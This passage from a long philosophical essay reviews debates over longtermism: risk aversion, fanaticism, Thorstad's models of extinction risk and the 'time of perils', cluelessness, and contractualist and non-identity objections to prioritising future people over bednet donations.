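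The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. At the same power, the result reverses if the miserable future has a one-in-30-million chance. Pettigrew also makes a more ambitious argument, which applies to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a mountain guide roped to seven other climbers should turn back if three of them would refuse a dangerous route, even if the rest would go on. He infers that when we choose for other people, we should give extra weight to the cautious ones, and many future people will probably be cautious.

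Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the guide should turn back simply because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that our choices affect how cautious future people will be, so there may be no fixed attitudes toward risk to consult.

Their best and more practical objection is that we can try to prevent the miserable future directly, for instance by making permanent dictatorship less likely. However cautious someone is, replacing a miserable future with a decent one is better than replacing it with extinction. Any realistic way of hastening extinction would also involve war or something equally terrible, which could make a miserable future more likely. If this is right, cautious longtermists should worry more about the worst futures than about extinction, but they would still be longtermists.

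### Are longtermist projects really long shots?

A donor who wants to secure an enormous future has to consider three chances: that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, that their own gift would prevent it, and that the enormous future would follow. People sometimes dismiss the whole debate because the first chance is not tiny. Paul Christiano, for example, estimated a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years, which is far higher than the mugger's odds. But the donor's decision also depends on the other two chances.

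In Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, a gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the billion dollars they consider, so it has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving humanity. Their main estimate puts the chance of a settled Solar System at one in a thousand. The chance that the gift brings about that future is therefore about one in ten trillion, yet nearly all of the gift's expected value comes from it. Raising the risk of catastrophe from their 0.1% to 15% makes this chance 150 times larger, but still only about one in 67 billion.

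In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier draft of the extinction argument, Pettigrew describes a donor in much the same position. A donation to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it preserves an expected 630 years of life. A donation to a longtermist fund has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preserving nine billion billion years of life, or an expected 9,000. The longtermist donation therefore has the higher expected value, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

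Greaves and MacAskill reply that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt against a one-in-a-million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees, but denies that the same odds justify every sacrifice, however large. That seems right. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, whereas the donor forgoes saving a child or two. A driver also makes thousands of trips, so the small risks add up to a substantial one, and crash records show that seatbelts work. Work to prevent extinction has no such record, and humanity can go extinct only once, so the results can't average out over thousands of cases.

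Voting is a closer comparison. Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 100 million people $1,000 better off. The vote is worth $10,000 to the country in expectation, and few people would call the voter a fanatic. One reason is that the voters together are certain to decide the result. A small donor to AI safety is also one of many, and it would be odd if 100,000 donors each had to refuse to contribute to something they ought to fund together. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million should therefore probably apply that threshold to the whole billion-dollar project, which clears it with a chance of one in 100,000, rather than to each gift, which falls below it.

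But the comparison with voting fails when the whole group's effort is also very unlikely to succeed. The complete search for the remaining large asteroids has only about a 1-in-300-billion chance of preventing extinction, however many people share the cost. Supporters could count the search as part of a much larger effort against all existential risks, but almost any project with a tiny chance of success could be justified by grouping it with a more promising one.

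Donors working together also cannot make a vast future possible if nobody can ever settle the Solar System. This matters a great deal for the asteroid search but hardly at all for the AI research, which can beat bednets without a vast future if it cuts the risk as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism survives even if we ignore tiny probabilities, and the case for the AI research does survive if Greaves and MacAskill are right about how much it cuts the risk. A donor who rejects fanaticism could reasonably fund the AI research but still choose bednets over the asteroid search.

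## Is reducing extinction risk really worth astronomically much?

Someone could accept gambles with tiny chances of success, count a life in the year 100,000 as equal to a life today, and still doubt that preventing extinction does as much good as longtermists think. David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, defends this doubt in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but questions their assumptions about the future. His main result is that making this century safer does less good when the risk of extinction is higher, unless the danger will soon pass.

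Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is high. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. But a bigger danger may not make prevention more valuable if it persists, because someone who escapes one danger only to face another just as bad the next day has not gained a long life.

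### What is one safer century worth?

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

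v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk r each century and gains value v from each century it survives. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk.

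For example, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth is worth the same, because it raises the chance of survival by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 1,000 centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth just one century. Removing a single percentage point of risk is worth less when risk is high. It is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

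Beckstead's much higher figure, which values a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk at a hundred centuries, depends on humanity having at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the chance of survival falls below 1% after 21 centuries. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years would require an average risk of about one in two million a century.

Two of Greaves and MacAskill's three examples also fare badly under this model. With ten billion lives a century and a 20% risk, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. If we keep their estimates of how much risk the money removes, the $1.2 billion asteroid search saves a sixth of one life, and pandemic preparedness costs about $11 million per life saved. But if AI safety research achieves what they assume, $1 billion of it still saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, half of what it costs to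 save a life with bednets.

Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people or happier ones. Thorstad therefore lets value grow, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one (linear growth), a hundred times as much (quadratic) or a thousand times as much (cubic). The value of the cut becomes fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the results are:

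| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth always helps, but it helps least when the risk is high, because humanity will probably not survive to the later centuries. We would expect roughly cubic growth if our descendants spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad points out that this expansion would have to begin soon to matter much.

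Perhaps people could make every future century safer, for instance by founding institutions that last. Thorstad shows that if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth a great deal more, 45 centuries, but nobody knows how to do that.

### If the danger soon passes

People who think existential risk is high now have a good reply. They can say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk will stay high for a while and then fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that technological civilizations either learn to limit their most dangerous inventions or destroy themselves.

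Suppose the danger lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is q per century. Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed fv. The second part, which matters more, covers the safe future after them, which is worth v(1 − q)/q if humanity reaches it. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. With a 10% cut (f), a 20% risk now (r), two dangerous centuries (N) and a later risk of 0.01% (q), the second part is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v.

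| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The formula reproduces every entry in Thorstad's table. His text attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but that appears to be a slip.)

Both conditions matter. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and has a long life ahead if they survive, while the other faces it for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

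Risk would have to fall by a factor of two thousand to go from 20% to 0.01%, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who still lacks patience, prudence and a sense of unity. Thorstad replies that they say little about why humanity would grow wiser or how much that would reduce risk. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has a reason to protect that 5%. If it began to care equally about everyone, its stake in preventing extinction would grow twentyfold, which is far too little to explain a two-thousandfold fall in risk.

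He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they care less about another television and more about staying alive, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its income on safety. Aschenbrenner's model shows that, under certain conditions, this could push extinction risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. The result also assumes that society divides its money optimally, while in practice each country would rather let the others pay.

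Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of the one-in-six total existential risk he estimates. Thorstad thinks a hostile AI in control of the whole Earth could probably also deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around other stars might be safer because of the distance, but reaching those stars would take many millennia.

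The largest gap in his case is AI. In a note, he sets aside the argument that a well-designed superintelligence could end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. Yet AI accounts for much of the danger that pessimists fear. Nuclear war can break out in any century while the weapons exist, but the danger from AI may lie mainly in the transition to machines more capable than people, which humanity might have to survive only once. This is a reasonable argument for expecting risk to fall somewhat, though not by any particular amount. The danger would return if someone could later build a hostile system that nothing could stop, and later inventions might bring new dangers.

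Longtermists can also reply that they do not need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value in the simple model. If the risk would instead fall to one in a hundred million, the cut is worth about 16,000 centuries. Most of the expected value therefore comes from the most optimistic possibility, as it came earlier from the largest future populations.

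### Mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He argues that longtermists confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods, leave out the other dangers humanity faces, and mistake the number of people a place could support for the number who will live there.

Thorstad's example of the first mistake comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that this calculation holds only if the cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires the average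 risk per century to be under two in a million. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists think it is today, and most of those centuries are beyond our control.

He concedes that Bostrom's statement is not strictly false. Cutting this century's risk does raise the chance of surviving the full billion years, but only by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of surviving all the later centuries. If that chance is 1%, Bostrom's 100 million lives become one million, still an enormous number. If every later century carries a 20% risk, practically nothing is left. How serious the mistake is therefore depends on whether the time of perils is real.

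The second mistake affects Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for their $250 billion pandemic programme. They assumed that if a pandemic didn't wipe out humanity, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But humanity could still die out in a nuclear war. The table gives the cost of each year of life gained, first as they calculated it, then with a total extinction risk of 20% a century, and then also assuming that the money makes only the present century safer.

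| Pandemic extinction risk per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | This century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 50 to 140 in a million | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1.6 to 80 in a million | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad estimates that good global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. After he makes both corrections, none of the pandemic estimates is that low. The top row comes closest, but it uses the method that Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves considered flawed. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, the costs in the last column of the lower two rows fall to between $1,800 and $150,000, still far above $100.

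His third correction is for falling birth rates. In 1965 women had more than five children each on average. By 2022 the figure was about 2.3, and in South Korea it was 1.1. Populations shrink in the long run when women have fewer than about two children each. Thorstad cites work by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if the world average settles at 1.66, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8 children the total is still only about 30 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, is more than 3,000 times larger.

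With so few people to come, bednets easily beat the asteroid search and pandemic preparedness, while the AI research breaks even at about 25 billion future people. Encouraging births might increase the number of future people more than preventing extinction would. Thorstad also reports an argument that a large war or famine could reduce that number by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would, because the survivors' descendants might never make up the loss.

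Some groups still have many children, and their descendants might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often do not share their parents' enthusiasm for large families. He is right that nobody should assume a full planet, but a projection that holds fertility constant for centuries is also very speculative. Even a 1% chance that the population recovers and reaches 10¹⁴ lives in total adds a trillion lives to the expected total, far more than the 30 billion in the main projection. Digital minds could also multiply without anyone raising children, and Thorstad accepts that his argument makes them more important to the longtermist case.

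Longtermists often say that their estimates are so large that they can accept any one of these corrections. Thorstad replies that the corrections reinforce one another. This is a fair point, but uncertainty limits how much they can reduce the estimates. If we give each of the three corrections an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of them applies. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate then falls from 10²⁴ to no less than 10²¹ future people. The estimate is still huge, but more of it depends on an unlikely combination of assumptions.

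### Effects that fade

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, the effects of what people do now might fade. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts from the poor record of long-range forecasts. Experts on politics and economics often do little better than chance, their accuracy falls as they look further ahead, and there is no good collection of forecasts for testing accuracy beyond a century. Tarsney then models whether our influence fades faster than the future grows.

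Tarsney imagines a philanthropist with $1 million. Giving it in cash to very poor people would yield about 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in good health. The philanthropist could instead fund research that might prevent extinction, for example from new diseases. To estimate the research's effect, Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, but uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

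After that thousand years, two kinds of event could cancel the benefit. Humanity might die out anyway, or, in the world where humanity had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the original difference still matters after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which shrinks towards zero.

For the scenario in which humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney assumes that civilization produces six billion QALYs a year, about as many as today, and the benefit lasts 1/r years on average. The research is therefore worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ r, or 0.00012/r QALYs. That exceeds 3,000 only if r is below four in 100 million a year, which means an average of more than 25 million years before anything cancels the benefit. Tarsney thinks this is very demanding, since a new intelligent species might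 well evolve sooner.

The result is very different if humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years. If settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time elapsed. Tarsney assumes 300 million people per star. The research then does more good than the cash if r is below about 1.8 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 1.8% a century. At one in 100,000 a year, it does about 100,000 times as much good. Ord's one in six, if repeated every century, would be about ten times the threshold. The model therefore also requires the danger to fall, though it allows a thousand years for this.

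Thorstad thinks Tarsney's model has humanity settling space too fast, because people who reach an empty planet have little reason to leave until it fills up. If each new colony takes a thousand years to mature and the next star is five light years away, humanity spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light. Using a later version of the model, which compares the research with a health programme worth 10,000 QALYs, he finds that this slower spread lowers the threshold from about 1.3% a century to about 0.15%.

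Tarsney argues against choosing a single value for each quantity, because a small chance of a favourable value can decide the result. If we assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is then at most one in a million a year, the research is worth more than 150 times as much as the cash. Adding small chances of much faster travel and of stars surrounded by computers running vast numbers of happy minds raises this to more than ten billion times.

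Thornley, summarizing the argument, calls the conclusion mixed. Longtermism passes the test for someone who simply maximizes expected value. But Tarsney warns that nearly all of its advantage could depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, in which case a donor would have to be close to a fanatic to act on it. He adds that someone more hopeful about research and space might put that probability above one in 100 million. The number that matters most in his model is r, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

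### Are we clueless about the far future?

Tarsney's model assumes that survival is good and that research makes it more likely. A more radical objection is that we have no idea whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish five versions of it and think none of them defeats their argument.

The simplest version applies to everything we do. A trip to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds, which can change when their children are conceived and so which children are born. A descendant of one of those children might start a war centuries later, or prevent one. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but argue that such effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from going to the shops than from staying at home. Funding AI safety is different, because it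 is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

This is convincing about shopping, but less so about AI safety. Safety research might also make AI more useful and encourage companies to build it faster. We have specific reasons to expect both good and harm from the research, and they do not obviously cancel out. A donor has to weigh them, and may reasonably be unsure which are stronger.

Another version concerns considerations nobody has thought of yet. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility and still choose sensibly given what we know now. That may make a choice rational, but the medieval longtermist could have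 said the same, so it gives us little reason to expect the choice to turn out well.

Critics also object that the probabilities are arbitrary, because two sensible people could give very different estimates of the chance that a research programme works. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize, but they reply, as they did to the sceptic about AI research, that probabilities low enough to favour bednets are unreasonable.

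Other philosophers conclude that when the evidence is so thin, we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and call one option better only if it comes out ahead across the entire range. Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety passes this test too, though they are less sure of it. The test would be easy to fail, because neither the research nor the nets come out ahead if the range includes even one reasonable estimate on which the research does more harm than good.

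The last version is about disliking unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they have to pick. They might prefer bednets to AI safety for the same reason. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, but also argue that it would not favour bednets. If you will already win $100 when a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, a second bet that pays $100 if the ball is black guarantees you $100. Similarly, humanity's chance of survival is already very uncertain, and funding pandemic preparedness need not make it more so. This reply works for donors who care about how the world turns out, but not for those who want to be confident that their own gift did some good.

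Thorstad also worries that if careful authors missed the three large factors he corrects for, there are probably others that nobody has found. We may know quite well how to look for asteroids but have little idea how much finding them is worth. But he was looking for reasons to lower the estimates, and a missing factor could also raise them.

### How many decisions does the argument cover?

Greaves and Tarsney's distinction between minimal and expansive longtermism left open how often far-future effects should settle a choice. Thorstad (2023), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that they rarely do, and gives three reasons why the far-future benefits of the best option are seldom large enough to swamp any near-future effects.

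Many effects die away quickly. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other effects may last, but we have such weak evidence about them that the possible good and harm largely cancel in expectation. And some actions that would do immense good for the far future may be unavailable to us because nobody has thought of them. Thorstad allows for exceptions, and grants that the US government's original search for large asteroids was probably one.

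Some critics think this exception concedes too much. A donor with $100 to give can always fund an asteroid search. If the effects of that gift last and it does more good than the best gift for the present, then longtermism applies to every decision about where to give money, even if the effects of other gifts fade. It may still not apply to other kinds of decisions, such as where to run bus routes.

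The reply is logically sound, but today's asteroid searches do less good per dollar than the early ones did, and they do more than bednets only if the expected future is very large. Many longtermists also think that AI could end human control within decades. If they are right, a search that protects humanity for the next century may matter for only a fraction of that time, and most of the people it was meant to save may never be born.

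## Do people suffering now have a stronger claim than future people?

Even if longtermists are right that $100 spent on preventing extinction does more expected good than $100 spent on bednets, a donor might still owe the money to a child with malaria. What someone ought to do can differ from what would do the most good. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to supply organs to five dying ones, although five deaths are worse than one. They also think parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons while other children go hungry.

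Greaves and MacAskill accept this and try to connect what is better with what people ought to do. Their axiological strong longtermism concerns only which options are better. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* also defends a deontic version, under which people facing today's most important decisions ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

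The argument for the deontic version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a great deal of good is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions facing people today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option close to the best.

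If the options closest to the best are also the ones that do most for the far future, deontic strong longtermism follows.

The first premise is modest enough to allow an absolute ban on torture and an absolute permission to save one's own child. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most people reject Kant's view that we must not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people also accept that they may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives.

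The second premise needs more support. Greaves and MacAskill say the stakes are high enough at least on their estimates of 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸ future people, but they don't make this claim for their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴. Moving a gift from one charity to another normally breaks no moral constraint, and a donor who has already decided how much to give sacrifices little by doing so. It is harder to say how much a donor or a country should give in total, because the argument might then imply that they should give nearly everything. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to what morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it.

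That seems right, but the personal sacrifice in the argument is the donor's. When a donor chooses the asteroid telescope, the children who go without nets lose the most. The argument counts their deaths only as part of the total good, where a large enough future population outweighs them.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh objects that the duty to help others is limited. She argues that we should help often enough, but may choose whom to help. Richard Chappell replies, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, with the case of someone whose finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. He argues that it would be indecent to refuse to press it because of a personal commitment to music. If only one button will work, some people might think it permissible to press a different one that supports the arts, but he says nobody would think so if the first button prevented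 a genocide.

Chappell's case shows that the freedom to choose a cause has limits, but it is less clear that a donor who chooses bednets exceeds those limits, because the nets also save lives. Chappell adds that a good person wants to do more than the minimum, so we should ask what we have most reason to do, whether or not we call it a duty. A critic then has to show that the claims of sick children make bednets the better choice, which is harder than showing that a donor may choose them.

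### Does anyone have a complaint?

On a person-affecting view, a child who dies of malaria loses something, but a person who is never conceived does not, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. According to City Journal, Kieran Setiya, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, finds it natural to think that killing 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as killing everyone. Parfit thought that killing the last 1% would make a far greater difference than killing the first 99%.

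Chappell argues that this view is hard to keep consistent. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, and they would refrain for the child's sake, even though the child would then never exist. If we can have a reason not to create someone for that person's own sake, why not a reason to create someone who would be happy? Defenders of the view answer that the miserable child would exist and could complain, whereas nobody exists to complain of not having been created. That is coherent, but it treats happiness and misery very differently. (Valuing future lives need not oblige anyone to have children, just as valuing kidney patients' lives does not oblige anyone to give up a kidney.)

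Longtermists can try to avoid this dispute by aiming to improve the lives of whoever will exist, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship. They then face the non-identity problem. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, illustrates it with Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives a child now, the child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a sighted child. (Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition.)

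Most people think Hiroko should wait. But waiting would not help the blind child, because a different egg and sperm would produce a different person. As long as the blind child's life is worth living, the child cannot complain of having been born. If even a trip to the shops can change which children are born, a policy that changes history will lead within a few centuries to an entirely different population. People living under a permanent dictatorship therefore could not say that preventing it would have made them better off, because they would then never have existed.

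Mogensen agrees that it would be better for Hiroko to wait but argues that she might not be required to. She could permissibly have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly remain childless if the only alternative were a sighted child. It would then be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child instead of the sighted one, and Mogensen finds no good explanation for such a rule. This is not a proof, because two permissions do not always combine to give a third. For example, you may break a lunch date to attempt a dangerous rescue, and you may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games.

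Raising the stakes does not obviously change the answer. If Hiroko faced the same choice thousands of times, she would presumably have the same permission each time, however large the total loss of wellbeing became.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also excuse governments from fighting climate change, since almost all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. This makes Mogensen's conclusion harder to accept, but it does not show where the reasoning about Hiroko goes wrong. Even if Mogensen is right that donors have no duty to fund work on the far future, they do nothing wrong by funding it and may do more good.

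### Can many tiny claims outweigh a grave one?

A different objection applies even if future people have the same kind of claim on us as anyone else. It begins with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think they should free him, however many viewers are watching.

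Mogensen uses Jones's case to argue against the idea that high stakes settle what we ought to do. With enough viewers, the enjoyment they would lose if he were rescued may add up to more than his pain. Leaving him there would require no sacrifice from the staff, and they would only be failing to help him, so the case also seems to count against the more careful premise in the stakes-sensitivity argument.

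Curran (2025) applies the same thought to risk in *Longtermism and aggregation*. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives. The money could instead fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million. If we compare people one at a time, each patient has a far stronger claim than any citizen.

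Some theories allow weaker claims to add up if they are serious enough. On these theories, ten people facing paralysis can outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Curran tests whether a claim is serious enough by asking what a person may refuse to sacrifice for someone else. If a child is choking on the other side of a road, a passer-by should cross to help, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. The passer-by may not put avoiding that risk ahead of the child's life, so Curran concludes that the claims of many people facing equally tiny risks cannot together outweigh the child's.

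But some risks that are tiny for each person are certain to kill somebody. Mogensen finds it extremely implausible that we should save one known patient rather than vaccinate other people, no matter how many. Curran can agree with him about vaccines. If each of the 100 million citizens faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. The philanthropist could then justify funding the research by the 50 people it saved. In a catastrophe, however, either everyone dies or nobody does. The philanthropist is almost certain that the research will save no one, and so has a much weaker justification to offer the ten patients.

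Bednets also reduce each person's risk only slightly. By GiveWell's estimate, the 46 million extra nets in the 2026 grant avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every 700 nets. If we looked only at each person's risk, we would also put the ten patients ahead of the nets. The case for nets is strong because malaria kills some people, rather than everyone or no one. Without nets, thousands of children will almost certainly die, although nobody knows which ones.

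Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, as can a voter, a protester or someone deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions. They think the person clearly has a duty to act in at least some of these cases. They concede that none of the examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This concession matters less because bednet donors cannot identify the people they save either. But an army is likely to affect the outcome of a war, while the whole asteroid search will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

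Curran recognizes that her argument may prove too much. In a companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she imagines a city of ten million people under a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone. The government can either make the city safe, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or cure one dying man. Few people would accept choosing the man, but contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject, seems to put him first because each citizen's claim is so weak.

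Curran first replies that we could judge whole programmes rather than individual projects. A country that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can expect to save lives eventually, even if most of the projects never do. She admits that this approach could justify a useless project because it belonged to a successful programme. It would also exclude a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, unless the theory allowed some claims to be added together. She doubts that it would help longtermists, who would need an impractical number of projects before one was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

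She also argues that evacuation plans work whenever a volcano erupts, so their chance of saving someone grows over time. Longtermist projects instead have poor odds because we cannot reliably control the far future. The asteroid search falls in between. Another large impact will happen eventually, but at one chance in a million per century, the average wait is 100 million years.

A person's claim depends on how much a project would reduce their risk, so a high risk alone does not strengthen it. The objection is much weaker when a project would reduce the risk a lot. Research that cut a 15% risk of death to 10%, for example, would help each person far more than a bednet does. Curran's argument therefore counts against work with little chance of success, whether that work would protect people living now or in a thousand years.

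Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, finds that the conflict can remain even when the benefits are reliable, if each future person gains only a little. Curran still thinks a plausible theory should let us guard against catastrophes and should not let small inconveniences outweigh a life, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both. She does not conclude that longtermism must be rejected.

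### Debts and relationships

The stakes-sensitivity argument applies only when there is no serious constraint, and a debt can be one. A driver who wrecks a neighbour's car cannot give the repair money to an asteroid search, even if the search would do much more good. If Belgium owes the Democratic Republic of the Congo compensation for colonial rule, making the year 100,000 safer does not repay that debt. This is a good objection wherever a debt exists, but it applies only to the money owed.

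People alive today already have a political advantage over future people. The blog post *What We Owe the Future* (2026), which shares its title with MacAskill's 2022 book, points out that legislators have no electoral reason to make sacrifices for people who cannot vote. A few institutions try to correct this. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue the government on behalf of future generations, and Wales and Hungary have created commissioners to represent people not yet born.

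We owe more to our families and friends than to strangers, but this gives most donors little reason to prefer bednets to reducing far-future risks, since the children who sleep under the nets are strangers too. Special obligations would favor those children only if living at the same time were itself a special relationship. It might be one because people alive today can cooperate with one another but not with someone in the year 3000. However, we do not usually think that a stranger who can do nothing for us has a weaker claim to rescue.

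Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola, Julian Savulescu and Nadira Faber found in a set of psychological studies that people who put their compatriots before foreigners are also more likely to put people alive now before future people. They describe the result in *Summary thread*, a collection of chapter summaries from *Essays on Longtermism*. The result suggests that the preference for the living is partly ordinary loyalty to one's own group. That does not make the preference wrong, since most people approve of some loyalties, such as a parent's loyalty to their child.

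### What must someone give up to reject longtermism?

Some critics think better moral principles would defeat longtermism whatever the facts about the future. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) works out what these critics would have to give up. He discusses only which outcomes are better, not what duties we have.

His simplest proof uses three outcomes. In the version below, Ann is alive now, and our choice determines whether Ben and Cai or Dee and Eli will live later. An "okay" life is still worth living.

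| Outcome | Alive now | Future person | Future person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | Ann: great | Ben: okay | Cai: okay |
| Better future | Ann: okay | Dee: great | Eli: great |
| Rearranged | Ann: great | Ben: great | Cai: okay |

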